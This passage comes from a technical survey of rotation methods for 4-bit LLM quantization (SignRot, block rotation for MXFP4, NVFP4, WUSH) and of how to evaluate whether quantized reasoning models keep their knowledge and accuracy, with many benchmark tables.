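$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq \max} x_i^2$$

Two equal bell curves merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than 2σ apart. Here the centres are 2|M|/√d apart, so the values split into two clusters when

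$$M^2 > \sum_{i\neq \max} x_i^2$$

The outlier's square must be larger than the sum of the squares of all the other channels, so at most one channel per token can meet this condition. In the example, the outlier meets it because its square is 49 and the other squares sum to 0.69.

Gim and colleagues measured a real case at the down-projection input in LLaMA-2-7B's second layer. One token had an outlier of 1,510, far above the threshold of about 58 for meeting the condition. After an ordinary randomized Hadamard rotation, all 11,008 values had magnitudes between 13.1 and 15.6. About 12 of the 16 points on an asymmetric 4-bit grid would fall in the empty gap between the positive and negative clusters. Aligning the signs cut the range from 31.3 to 2.5.

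To choose which channel to align, SignRot runs one calibration passage through the model and picks the channel with the largest activation at each down-projection. It then flips the signs of the rotated values to match that channel's row of the Hadamard matrix. One fixed set of flips is usually enough because massive activations tend to stay in the same channel.

The paper's main results overstate what the sign flips contribute. They compare SignRot, which needs asymmetric activations, with QuaRot in its usual symmetric form. A separate test gave both methods the same asymmetric grid. The table shows WikiText-2 perplexity and average accuracy on six short tests at W4A4KV4, with GPTQ for the weights:

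| Model | QuaRot, symmetric | QuaRot, asymmetric | QuaRot with SignRot, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 6.12, 66.5% | 6.06, 66.6% | 6.05, 66.7% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 8.15, 66.7% | 7.94, 67.2% | 7.88, 67.6% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 6.60, 70.5% | 6.16, 72.3% | 5.88, 72.7% |

The first two rows are averages of ten runs each, and the third is from a single run. On LLaMA-3-70B, the asymmetric grid accounts for 1.8 of the 2.3 points gained. The sign flips add 0.03 points on LLaMA-2-7B and 0.45 on each LLaMA-3 model.

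Adding SignRot to SpinQuant lowered LLaMA-3-70B's perplexity from 6.38 to 5.45 and raised its accuracy from 71.2% to 73.5%. SpinQuant already used asymmetric activations, but Gim and colleagues also tuned the clipping for the SignRot version, so the flips may not account for the whole improvement. Adding SignRot to DartQuant raised accuracy on three models and lowered it on two, always by less than half a point.

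The gains are small partly because the split is rare. In most of the models tested, the first layer with the problem had only about one such token in 2,048. That token still matters because later tokens attend to it as an attention sink. When Gim and colleagues quantized only this layer, SignRot reduced the KL divergence between the quantized model's output probabilities and the original's by 36 to 61%. When they quantized every layer, the reduction was 2 to 4.5%. SignRot also did nothing for the last layers, where a token often has two extreme channels of similar size and one set of flips can't align both.

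The flips added 0.4% to LLaMA-2-7B's running time on an RTX 3090. The asymmetric grid added more, lengthening a test with a 2,048-token prompt and 128 output tokens from 2.04 to 2.19 seconds.

### Aiming the rotation at outlier channels or tokens

SignRot keeps the Hadamard matrix and changes only signs. DuQuant, a method from 2024, builds the rotation itself around the outliers. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DuQuant++*, describe the original procedure:

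1. Rescale the channels as in SmoothQuant.
2. Divide them into blocks, typically of 128 or 256. Find the channel with the largest outlier, rotate to spread that outlier over its block, and repeat. Keep the number of repetitions that gives the smallest peak.
3. Reorder the channels in a zigzag pattern, dealing the large ones out among the blocks so that no block has too many.
4. Rotate within each block again.

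Steps 3 and 4 are necessary because all the blocks of a token share one integer scale.

This extra work doesn't clearly help on older models. In results that Jokar collected for LLaMA-2-7B at W4A4, DuQuant's perplexity was 6.28 in its own paper and 6.20 in another team's test, compared with 6.19 for QuaRot.

*DFRot* focuses on tokens instead of channels. As Jokar describes it, the method alternates between solving for the rotation that best fits the quantized activations and recomputing the scale and zero-point. The fit gives more weight to tokens with massive activations, since a random Hadamard matrix helps them least. Like SpinQuant's trained rotations, the resulting rotation has no fast transform, so it suits places where it can be folded into the weights.

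PrefixQuant places the tokens that most often carry massive activations in a short fixed prefix and stores their keys and values at high precision. The remaining tokens then have few extreme values, which ordinary rotations can handle. LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity was 5.93 with PrefixQuant, about 0.26 lower than with QuaRot.

### How MXFP4 and NVFP4 round

Everything so far has assumed an evenly spaced integer grid. A 4-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the mantissa. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. These values are 0.5 apart near zero and 2 apart at the largest magnitudes.

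MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use this grid but choose their scales differently. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values a scale that must be a power of two:

$$s = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 \max_i |x_i| \rfloor - 2}$$

After division by s, the largest value in the block lies between 4 and 8, but the grid ends at 6. Clipping therefore reduces the largest values in some blocks to 6, while other blocks never use the grid point at 6.

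NVFP4 gives each block of 16 values an 8-bit floating-point scale. The scale has three mantissa bits, so it can come close to the ideal scale, which is the block's largest value divided by 6. A second scale for the whole matrix keeps the block scales within the range of the 8-bit format.

The next table shows (7, 0.7, −0.4, 0.2) rounded to each grid. It treats the four values as a whole block and omits NVFP4's matrix scale. The last column gives the squared error when the Hadamard rotation is applied before rounding.

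| Grid | Values after rounding | Squared error | Squared error with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integers | 7, 1, 0, 0 | 0.29 | 0.045 |
| MXFP4 | 6, 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 1.09 | 1.69 |
| NVFP4 | 6.75, 0.56, −0.56, 0 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

The floating-point grids preserve the small values better than the integer grid does, because their points are close together near zero. After the rotation, all four values are large and fall where the points are far apart. In MXFP4, all four become 3, the largest value in the block's grid, because 2.85 rounds up and the other three are clipped.

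The MXFP4 result depends heavily on how the scale is rounded. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called Midmax, which raises the scale to the next power of two when the scaled maximum reaches 7. With Midmax, the error in the example is 1.29 without the rotation and 0.29 with it, so the rotation now helps. The rule matters much less across real models, where it raised average accuracy by 0.12 points and helped in 67% of the settings tested.

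MXFP4's coarse scale also makes training less efficient. Jokar cites an Nvidia experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model needed 36% more text in MXFP4 than in NVFP4 to reach the same loss.

### Keeping the rotation inside an MXFP4 block

QuaRot mixes all the channels of a row. *Block Rotation is All You Need for MXFP4 Quantization* (2025) found that this often harms MXFP4, and proposed a separate Hadamard rotation for each block of 32 channels. The table gives the paper's results with 4-bit weights and activations. Accuracy is averaged over five tests of common sense and simple science.

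| Method | LLaMA-3-8B perplexity | LLaMA-3-8B accuracy | LLaMA-3.2-3B perplexity | LLaMA-3.2-3B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.14 | 65.9% | 7.81 | 61.6% |
| Round-to-nearest | 8.23 | 60.6% | 10.27 | 55.2% |
| Global rotation, round-to-nearest | 9.56 | 59.3% | 13.36 | 51.6% |
| GPTQ | 7.68 | 61.5% | 9.50 | 55.4% |
| Global rotation, GPTQ | 7.68 | 61.6% | 9.92 | 55.9% |
| SpinQuant | 7.62 | 61.9% | 9.85 | 56.2% |
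| Block rotation, GPTQ | 7.14 | 63.5% | 9.41 | 56.9% |

With round-to-nearest, the global rotation was worse than no rotation. GPTQ repaired most of the damage, but adding the global rotation to GPTQ still helped little. The random block rotation beat even SpinQuant's trained global rotation. Training the block rotation lowered LLaMA-3.2-3B's perplexity to 9.08 but barely changed LLaMA-3-8B's. Perplexity was lowest when the rotation was the same width as the block.

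According to the paper, a global rotation makes quantization less accurate in the blocks that have no outlier. For example, a row might hold 4,096 values with a root mean square of 0.5, apart from one outlier of 64. A global rotation spreads the outlier across the row, adding or subtracting 1 at every position, which raises the root mean square to about 1.1 in all 128 blocks. This would help if one integer scale covered the whole row, because the outlier would already have made the grid coarse for every value. In MXFP4, though, 127 of the blocks had their own fine scales, and the rotation makes those coarser. A block rotation limits the damage to the outlier's own block.

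Measurements on LLaMA-3-8B fit this account. Global rotation removed the roughly 1% of activations above 3 but raised the share above 1.5 from about 5% to 11%. The scales of more than 70% of the ordinary blocks grew substantially.

Jokar doubts that this is the full explanation, because it covers only the blocks that get worse. A rotation preserves total energy, so any energy the ordinary blocks gain comes from the outlier's block. If both kinds of rotation flattened their values perfectly, the squares of the block maxima would add up to the same total. Any difference must come from imperfect flattening, and nobody has yet measured whether that is enough to explain the gap.

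Global rotation was less harmful in other experiments. Frumkin and colleagues at AMD tested six Llama and Qwen3 models and found that rotations of every width improved MXFP4's average accuracy on commonsense tests, although global rotation helped less than block rotation. With GPTQ or Qronos, block rotation added about one point. The best MXFP4 version of Qwen3-8B used a global rotation. These tests included several ways of choosing the scales, which may have reduced harmful clipping of rotated values.

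### MR-GPTQ and a harder test

Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, combined block rotation with GPTQ in a method called MR-GPTQ. The method also searches for scales that minimize the rounding error, instead of taking them from the largest values. After fixing the scales, it rounds the columns with the largest Hessian entries first, then restores the original column order. Restoring the order avoids a slowdown of 10 to 20% in ordinary GPTQ software that reorders columns, which often has to shuffle the activations to match while the model runs.

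Their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include GSM8K, so they are more informative about reasoning than the commonsense averages. The table gives the GSM8K score, then the average of GSM8K, MMLU with written reasoning, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. At 16 bits, these are 85.1% and 78.9%. The integer format uses groups of 32.

| Method | 4-bit integers | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 74.7%, 73.1% | 67.9%, 69.3% | 78.4%, 74.7% |
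| Block rotation, round-to-nearest | 79.6%, 74.8% | 72.5%, 70.5% | 78.0%, 74.1% |
| QuaRot, round-to-nearest | not tested | 56.9%, 62.9% | 77.4%, 74.1% |
| SpinQuant | not tested | 68.2%, 69.4% | 76.1%, 73.7% |
| SmoothQuant | not tested | 68.5%, 70.3% | 79.5%, 75.7% |
| GPTQ | 76.7%, 73.2% | 68.5%, 70.6% | 82.6%, 75.7% |
| MR-GPTQ | not tested | 75.7%, 73.7% | 80.8%, 75.8% |

In MXFP4, the choice of rotation changes the GSM8K score by more than 15 points. QuaRot's global rotation lowers it by 11 points, while block rotation raises it by nearly 5. With MR-GPTQ, the model scores 7 points higher than with plain GPTQ but still 9 points below the original.

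Using more bits for the activations can close that gap. Frumkin and colleagues used MXFP6, a 6-bit format with the same kind of scale, for this model's activations and kept the weights in MXFP4. With the best settings they found, the GSM8K score rose from 79.6% to 85.7%, level with the 85.4% they measured at 16 bits. The weights take no more memory than before, but the setup is no longer W4A4.

Block rotation doesn't slow the model much. For rotations up to 128 channels wide, fetching the data takes longer than the arithmetic, so even a dense matrix without a fast transform runs about as quickly as a Hadamard one. In MXFP4, Llama-3.3-70B ran up to 2.2 times as fast as at 16 bits on an Nvidia B200, and nearly 4 times as fast on an RTX 5090. MXFP4 multiplications were up to 15% faster than NVFP4 ones on the B200.

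### Why NVFP4 gains little from rotation

In the NVFP4 column, no rotation improves on plain round-to-nearest, and MR-GPTQ does no better than GPTQ. Egiazarian and colleagues give two reasons.

Whether a rotation helps depends partly on the size of the block. Weights and activations have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and a rotation brings their distribution close to a bell curve. In a large block, heavy tails produce a maximum so far above the other values that most of them round to zero, and a rotation prevents this. In a block of 16, the maximum is usually less extreme. Most values are close to zero, where the floating-point grid has its finest spacing, so a rotation that flattens this peak increases the average error.

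The second reason is that, without rotation, NVFP4's scale represents the largest value almost exactly. In the four-value example, 7 becomes 6.75. With rotation, it becomes 7.56 once the rotation is undone, because the rounding errors of all four values now affect the outlier. This loss of accuracy is smaller in MXFP4, because its power-of-two scale often misrepresents the largest value even without rotation.

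A further experiment isolated the effect of the grid by keeping NVFP4's scales and blocks of 16 but replacing the 4-bit floating-point values with 4-bit integers. With round-to-nearest, block rotation raised the average from 75.1% to 75.7% for integers but lowered it from 74.7% to 74.1% for floating-point values. These differences are only about twice the variation between runs, but they go in the direction the theory predicts.

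Jokar describes another mechanism, from a 2026 analysis by Ordentlich and Polyanskiy. Floating-point rounding errors are roughly proportional to the values themselves, so an error does most harm where a large activation meets a large weight. Consider two uncorrelated channels whose activations have mean squares of 100 and 1, while their weights have mean squares of 1 and 100. If rounding adds an error equal to a fraction r of each activation's mean square, the squared output error is

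$$r\,(100\times 1 + 1\times 100) = 200r$$

A 2×2 Hadamard rotation makes all four mean squares 50.5. The error becomes 2 × 50.5² × r, or about 5,100r, because both channels now have large activations and large weights. Real layers are much less extreme. In one Llama-3-8B layer, a rotation reduced the error of 8-bit integers by the equivalent of 1.6 bits but increased the error of 8-bit floating-point numbers by the equivalent of about 0.2 bits.

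Frumkin and colleagues found the same pattern in NVFP4 models. They combined three widths of rotation with three rounding methods, and rotation lowered average accuracy in eight of the nine combinations. The exception, a 32-channel rotation with Qronos, gained 0.10 points. Even so, the highest-scoring NVFP4 version of four of the six models used some rotation. This is weak evidence for rotating, because picking the highest score from many settings favors lucky results, but the average result doesn't necessarily apply to every model.

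### What no rotation can change

A rotation preserves a row's Euclidean length, so it can't bring the largest absolute value below the row's root mean square. For the LLaMA-2-7B token with the outlier of 1,510, that limit is about 14.4. The Hadamard matrix brings the maximum down to 15.6, so a better rotation could lower it by only about 1.2 more. SignRot instead improves the rounding by fitting the sign pattern to the quantization grid.

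A rotation also cannot change the total energy of the activations or the weights. In the two-channel example, both totals are 101 before and after rotation. Once the values are flat, the output error depends on the product of these totals, so every rotation that flattens both the activations and the weights gives an error of 5,100r. Rescaling can reduce this error. If the first channel's activations are divided by √10, the second's are multiplied by √10, and the reverse is done to the weights, all four mean squares become 10 and the error returns to 200r. The values are also flat, so an integer grid would benefit too.

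WUSH, a 2026 method that Jokar explains in detail, does this along directions that mix several channels. For each block it computes

$$T = H\,S^{-1/2}\,U^\top W'^\top$$

and applies T to the activations and its inverse to the weights. W′ comes from the average products of pairs of weights in the block, and a matching X′ comes from the activations. U and S come from the singular value decomposition W′ᵀX′ = USVᵀ. The factors to the right of H balance the activations against the weights, and the Hadamard matrix H then flattens both. In the example, U is the identity and S is 10 times the identity, which gives exactly the rescaling above.

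The balancing is harmful without the Hadamard step. In one query matrix quantized to 4-bit integers, it raised the layer's loss from 170 to 213. In the tests Jokar reports, the two steps together gave the best average accuracy on both floating-point formats, but by only 0.70 points on MXFP4 and 0.26 on NVFP4. The WUSH paper describes the method's NVFP4 gains as often within the variation between runs. Running WUSH took about 1.3% longer than running a block Hadamard rotation.

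DuQuant++ still uses a rotation but fits it to the data. Because each MXFP4 block has its own scale, Lin and colleagues drop DuQuant's reordering and second rotation and use a single rotation 32 channels wide. On LLaMA-3-8B, DuQuant++ with GPTQ had a perplexity of 6.88, 0.41 lower than MR-GPTQ's, and an average accuracy of 67.1% on seven short tests, one point higher than MR-GPTQ's. The method also rescales channels as SmoothQuant does, so the rotation may not account for the whole gain.

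Rotation also can't remove a constant offset. Jokar cites BASE-Q's finding that differences between channel averages caused up to 85% of a layer's rounding error in a rotated Qwen2.5-3B. An asymmetric grid, as in SignRot, absorbs an offset that all channels share, while BASE-Q learns a separate correction for each channel.

### Choosing by format

The table lists suggested starting points. Most of the evidence for the floating-point rows comes from models with up to 8 billion parameters and from short tests.

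| Format and setting | Start with | If accuracy is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integer weights, 16-bit activations | AWQ or GPTQ in groups of 128, without rotation | Try ParoQuant, or a Hadamard rotation with GPTQ |
| 4-bit integer weights and activations, one scale per token | QuaRot's rotations, GPTQ and asymmetric activations | Learn the transform, as in SpinQuant or FlatQuant; add SignRot if one channel dominates a down-projection input |
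| MXFP4 weights and activations | Hadamard rotation in blocks of 32, with GPTQ | Try DuQuant++ or WUSH, or use MXFP6 for activations |
| NVFP4 weights and activations | GPTQ or Qronos, without rotation | Try SmoothQuant, and test a block rotation on the particular model |
| 4-bit integer key-value cache | Hadamard rotation within each head | Give keys more bits than values |

### What released models use

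Jokar examined the model cards and code of several 4-bit releases up to mid-2026 and found that they broadly follow the same division by format. Nvidia released Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-FP4 in NVFP4, with 4-bit weights and activations, and mentions no rotation for it, although the company's quantization software offers a Hadamard rotation as an option.

DeepSeek's 4-bit release stores most of its experts' weights in a 4-bit floating-point format without rotating them. It does rotate the queries and keys of its indexer. The indexer selects which earlier tokens to attend to. The code rounds these queries and keys in blocks of 32 with power-of-two scales, as in MXFP4. A similar component on the ordinary attention path has the rotation switched off. DeepSeek kept the indexer's rotation even though it also trained the indexer with simulated 4-bit rounding, so the model could adapt to the errors.

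Meta released one model in two versions, both with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. It quantized one after training, using SpinQuant and GPTQ, and produced the other through quantization-aware training, without rotation. gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking also went through quantization-aware training, and their weights aren't rotated either. Qwen3-32B-AWQ uses AWQ's channel scaling.

The program llama.cpp applies a Hadamard transform by default whenever it quantizes the key-value cache and the width of an attention head is a multiple of 64. This may be the most common rotation among people who run models on their own computers. The program applies it while the model runs, because it can't fold a rotation into weights that someone else has already quantized.

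## Testing whether knowledge and reasoning survive

Most of the scores that favor one rotation over another come from perplexity and multiple-choice tests, which tell us little about how well a model works through long solutions or recalls rare facts. An evaluation of a finished 3- or 4-bit model should compare it with the 16-bit original on the same hard multi-step problems and on the same closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory. It should sample several answers to each problem and subtract the score expected from guessing.

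### Testing the exact build

Two models quantized with the same method and bit width can perform very differently. In *A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran FlatQuant with its default settings on Huawei's Ascend chips. At W4A4KV4, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost an average of 39.0 points across five reasoning tests. Liu and colleagues had measured a loss of 4.5 points on GPUs with the same method, model and tests.

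Luo and colleagues simulated the 4-bit rounding in higher precision, so 4-bit arithmetic on the chip can't explain the gap. On Ascend, FlatQuant's training did not converge in a few layers, and one such layer was enough to ruin a model. For LLaMA-3-8B, tuning the training separately for each layer raised the average on six short tests from 29.2% to 67.2%, compared with 71.2% for the default settings on another chip.

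The quantization software matters too. Lee and colleagues used the same program to make 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ versions of Llama-3.1-70B. On GPQA, scaled so that guessing scores zero, the original model scored 16.5, the 4-bit version 14.0 and the 8-bit version 2.8. 8-bit quantization should do less damage than 4-bit, so something probably went wrong with the 8-bit file or its test run. Only a test of the file and software that users will run can catch such a fault.

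### Correcting for guessing

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, report the share of above-chance accuracy that remains, the same measure used earlier for Qwen3's MMLU scores:

$$\text{retention} = 100\times\frac{A_q - A_r}{A_{16} - A_r}$$

Here A_q is the quantized model's accuracy, A₁₆ the original's, and A_r the accuracy expected from random guessing. For tests with free-form answers, A_r is about zero.

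Correcting for guessing matters most when a model has collapsed. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose 4-bit cache failed scored 28.8% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 50.0% at 16 bits. Its raw score was 58% of the original, but guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so retention after the correction is only 15%. The formula is less useful when the original model barely beats guessing. If the original scores 27% on a four-choice test, a one-point change in the quantized model's score moves retention by 50 percentage points.

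Checking answers with a program is more reliable than having another model grade them. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, and quantized models gained about one point out of ten on reasoning. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that GPT-4 favored shorter answers and had accepted a wrong one.

### Telling a loss from noise

A single run on n problems, with a success rate of p, has a standard error of

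$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 60%, the standard error is 8.9 points for one year's 30 AIME problems and 4.5 points for 120 problems. The standard error of the difference between two separate runs is √2 times as large, or 12.6 and 6.3 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation only if the difference is at least about twice its standard error.

Comparing the two models problem by problem is more precise than comparing their overall scores. Suppose the quantized model fails 12 of 120 problems that the original solved and solves 5 that the original failed. The net loss is 7 problems, or 5.8 points, with a standard error of about √17/120, or 3.4 points. The loss is less than twice its standard error, so this result alone wouldn't show that quantization lowered accuracy.

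Repeated samples reduce the noise from random token choices. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran each combination of model and prompting strategy 30 times and found that scores overlapped so much that comparing single runs could reverse a ranking. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how vision models count objects, estimates the standard deviation σ from repeated runs and ignores any gap between two single runs below 1.96σ√2. Its pooled σ of 0.70 points gives a threshold of 1.9 points. But σ ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points across models and conditions, so it is best to measure σ on the model being tested.

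Repeated sampling, even 20 samples of each of 30 problems, can't correct for an unrepresentative set of problems. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), another test of vision models, identifies the choice of questions as the larger source of uncertainty.

A higher score after quantization can also be noise. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on GPQA before quantization and 58.1% after 4-bit GPTQ quantization. Rounding the weights is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of science.

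### Seven reasoning models on five benchmarks

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest of these long-reasoning tests, on seven models from early 2025. Six are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on 800,000 selected outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Four are Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two are LLaMA models with 8 and 70 billion. The seventh, QwQ-32B, was trained to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, which has a model produce its own solutions and rewards the good ones.

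The benchmarks were AIME-120 (120 competition problems from 2022 to 2025), MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The study quantized weights with AWQ and GPTQ, and the cache with QuaRot and KVQuant*. KVQuant*, a simplified version of an earlier method, gives each key channel its own scale. For quantizing weights, activations and cache together, the study compared SmoothQuant, QuaRot and FlatQuant, plus MXFP4 at 4 bits.

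The table gives the change in average score, in points, for the best method at each setting. KV4 and KV3 quantize only the KV cache.

| Model | 16-bit average | W4A16 | W3A16 | KV4 | KV3 | W4A4KV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.7% | −1.4 | −10.7 | −1.3 | −11.0 | −10.3 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3% | +0.6 | −4.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 | −10.4 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 71.9% | −1.6 | −2.8 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −4.5 |
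| Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.5% | −0.8 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −2.2 | −2.3 |
| Distill-LLaMA-8B | 59.7% | −1.6 | −13.4 | +0.4 | −4.0 | −5.8 |
| Distill-LLaMA-70B | 74.1% | −2.6 | −7.2 | −0.6 | −2.9 | −3.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.0% | −0.1 | −2.2 | +1.6 | −4.4 | −0.8 |

Four-bit weights or a 4-bit cache lowered every model's score by less than three points. Three-bit weights lowered scores by 2 to 13 points, and size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 70B LLaMA lost more than twice as much as the 32B Qwen. These figures are slightly optimistic because they come from whichever method turned out best, while an engineer has to choose one beforehand.

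At 3 bits, GPTQ beat AWQ on four models and lost on three. On the 8B LLaMA it lost 27.0 points, twice as many as AWQ. Two other studies ran similar tests on what appears to be the same 7B Qwen model. Liu and colleagues found a loss of 6.8 points with AWQ and 4.5 with GPTQ, Luo and colleagues found 5.8 and 6.2, and *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* reports 6.2 and 7.5. These results establish the size of the loss fairly well, but not which method is better.

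GPTQ's results also depend on the calibration text. On the 1.5B model, 3-bit GPTQ averaged 28.3% when calibrated on WikiText-2 and 38.1% when calibrated on the model's own solutions to mathematics problems. The same switch raised the average by 1.8 points for AWQ and by only 0.2 for FlatQuant at W4A4KV4. FlatQuant's small gain is some evidence that transforms trained on Wikipedia articles also work for long mathematical solutions, though it comes from only one small model.

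For a fixed amount of memory, a large model at 3 bits can still be a better choice than a smaller one at 16 bits. The 3-bit 32B Qwen takes about as much memory as the 16-bit 7B Qwen, but it scored 51.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 35.5% for the 7B model.

### W4A4KV4 and harder problems

At W4A4KV4, the 32B Qwen lost 2.33 points on average with FlatQuant, 4.80 with QuaRot and 12.19 with MXFP4. The losses varied a lot between tests:

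| Test | 16 bits | FlatQuant | QuaRot | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.4% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65.2% | 59.1% | 60.6% | 55.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.9% | 54.9% | 48.9% | 33.6% |
| AIME-120 | 61.7% | 57.5% | 50.8% | 35.8% |

Testing the MXFP4 model only on GSM8K would show a loss of about one point, but the model solved 31 fewer AIME problems than the original. The AIME loss is about four times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be noise. FlatQuant's loss of five AIME problems is much less certain. The study doesn't mention a rotation or GPTQ for MXFP4, and MR-GPTQ's results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggest that a better quantizer would recover part of the loss.

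*Exploring the Trade-Offs*, by Lee and colleagues, disputes that quantization always lowers scores more on harder tasks. In one of its examples, 4-bit GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score by 16.5 points on HellaSwag but by only 3.9 on the hardest MATH problems. But the model had scored only 4.2 on those problems before quantization, so it lost over 90% of its score there, while it kept about half of its above-chance accuracy on HellaSwag.

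The same effect appears in the 1.5B reasoning model with 3-bit AWQ. Its score fell 36 points on MATH-500 and 18 on AIME, but its AIME score was only 21.7 before quantization. It kept 78% of its original score on GSM8K, 58% on MATH-500 and 15% on AIME, so comparing retention instead of points lost resolves part of the disagreement.

Lee and colleagues found that AWQ hardly changed MMLU scores, while scores on easier tests sometimes fell by more than three points. MMLU is hard mainly because it requires knowledge, and the model only has to choose an answer. The best problems for testing multi-step reasoning are ones the unquantized model solves about half to two-thirds of the time, because a drop after quantization is then easy to see.

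Newer models show similar damage. *CodeQuant2* (2026) reports that at W4A4, earlier quantization methods caused large drops in Qwen3 reasoning models' scores on the 2025 and 2026 AIME problems. Even quantizing only the weights to 4 bits can harm reasoning. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a 4-bit GPTQ version of L1, a model whose reasoning length users can control, and its scores fell significantly on law-school admission questions, AIME and GPQA at every length.

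### Small models with huge key biases

The 1.5B and 7B Qwen models failed almost completely with some methods. With a 4-bit cache, QuaRot averaged 2.5% on the smaller model and 6.3% on the larger one. Liu and colleagues traced this to the models' biases, which are fixed numbers that a layer adds to the result of its multiplication. In the 1.5B model, one of the biases added to the keys is as large as 402.

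QuaRot's cache stores key values in groups of 128 from the same token, with one scale per group. If one channel contains 402, a 4-bit asymmetric grid has a step of at least 402/15, or about 27. A Hadamard rotation across 128 channels turns the 402 into values of about ±35.5, so the grid has to cover a range of 71 and its step is still about 4.7. That is probably too coarse to preserve most of the differences between ordinary keys. At 8 bits the step would be about 0.28, and QuaRot's 8-bit version of the 1.5B model lost no accuracy.

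A bias is the same for every token, so the cache doesn't need to store it. KVQuant* can quantize the keys before the layer adds the bias, and the software then adds the exact bias back. This raised the 7B model's average with a 4-bit cache from 7.5% to 61.6%, close to the original 63.3%. (Oddly, without the fix, a 3-bit cache scored 46.8%, far better than the 4-bit one.)

FlatQuant had a related problem with short calibration passages. The step that encodes a token's position mixes neighboring key channels by an amount that depends on the position, so the large values spread differently as the text gets longer. Maps trained on short passages don't account for this change. With 2,048-token calibration passages, the 1.5B model averaged 32.5% at W4A4KV4. With 4,096 tokens it averaged 38.4%, the result in the table above, which is a loss of 10.3 points. With 8,192 tokens it averaged 43.0%, which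 reduced the loss to 5.7 points.

### Distilled and reinforcement-trained models

Liu and colleagues conclude that quantization hurts reinforcement-trained models more than distilled ones. They suggest that distillation produces more stable internal representations, but they didn't test this explanation. Their average losses, in points, for two models of the same size give only partial support:

| Setting | Method | Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B |
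|---|---|---|---|
| W3A16 | AWQ | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| W3A16 | GPTQ | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| KV3 | KVQuant* | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| KV3 | QuaRot | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| W4A4KV4 | MXFP4 | 12.2 | 16.7 |
| W4A4KV4 | QuaRot | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| W4A4KV4 | FlatQuant | 2.3 | 0.8 |

QwQ lost more in five of the seven comparisons but less with GPTQ and FlatQuant. When each setting used its best method, QwQ lost more only with the 3-bit cache. One model of each kind is too few to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences in training.

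### Knowledge falls about as far as reasoning

None of these five benchmarks is a closed-book test of facts. Zhou and colleagues included such a test in a study of 76 quantized models, which they made from ten Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They quantized only the weights. They applied GPTQ to all ten models at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, and round-to-nearest, AWQ and SpQR to six of them at 4 and 3 bits.

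They sorted eleven tests into three groups. Common sense includes HellaSwag, PIQA and three similar tests. Knowledge consists of MMLU and TriviaQA, where the model writes the answer to a trivia question from memory. Reasoning consists of GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and MathQA. Each group counts equally in the overall figure. The next table averages retention, in percent, over the six models that all four methods covered:

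| Method | Overall, 4 bits | Overall, 3 bits | Common sense, 3 bits | Knowledge, 3 bits | Reasoning, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 94.2 | 52.8 | 69.3 | 47.7 | 41.5 |
| AWQ | 91.9 | 80.5 | 89.7 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| GPTQ | 96.1 | 82.1 | 91.9 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| SpQR | 97.3 | 91.1 | 96.2 | 89.4 | 87.8 |

At 3 bits, the models lost nearly as much knowledge as reasoning, and common sense declined less than either with every method. With GPTQ, four of the six models lost slightly more knowledge than reasoning. A 3-bit model may therefore fail a problem because it can no longer produce the right formula, even if it can still carry out the steps.

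The comparison between methods is less clear. SpQR keeps some weights at 16 bits, so it uses more memory than the others at the same nominal width. AWQ did worse than round-to-nearest at 4 bits on five of the six models. This is surprising because AWQ is designed to improve on round-to-nearest, and it may point to a problem with the settings used for AWQ.

The effect of size is easier to see in the Qwen3 family, which Zhou and colleagues quantized with GPTQ and tested on nine of the benchmarks. The figures are again retention in percent:

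| Qwen3 model | Overall, 4 bits | Common sense, 3 bits | Knowledge, 3 bits | Reasoning, 3 bits | Overall, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 70.8 | 55.3 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| 1.7B | 80.7 | 70.2 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
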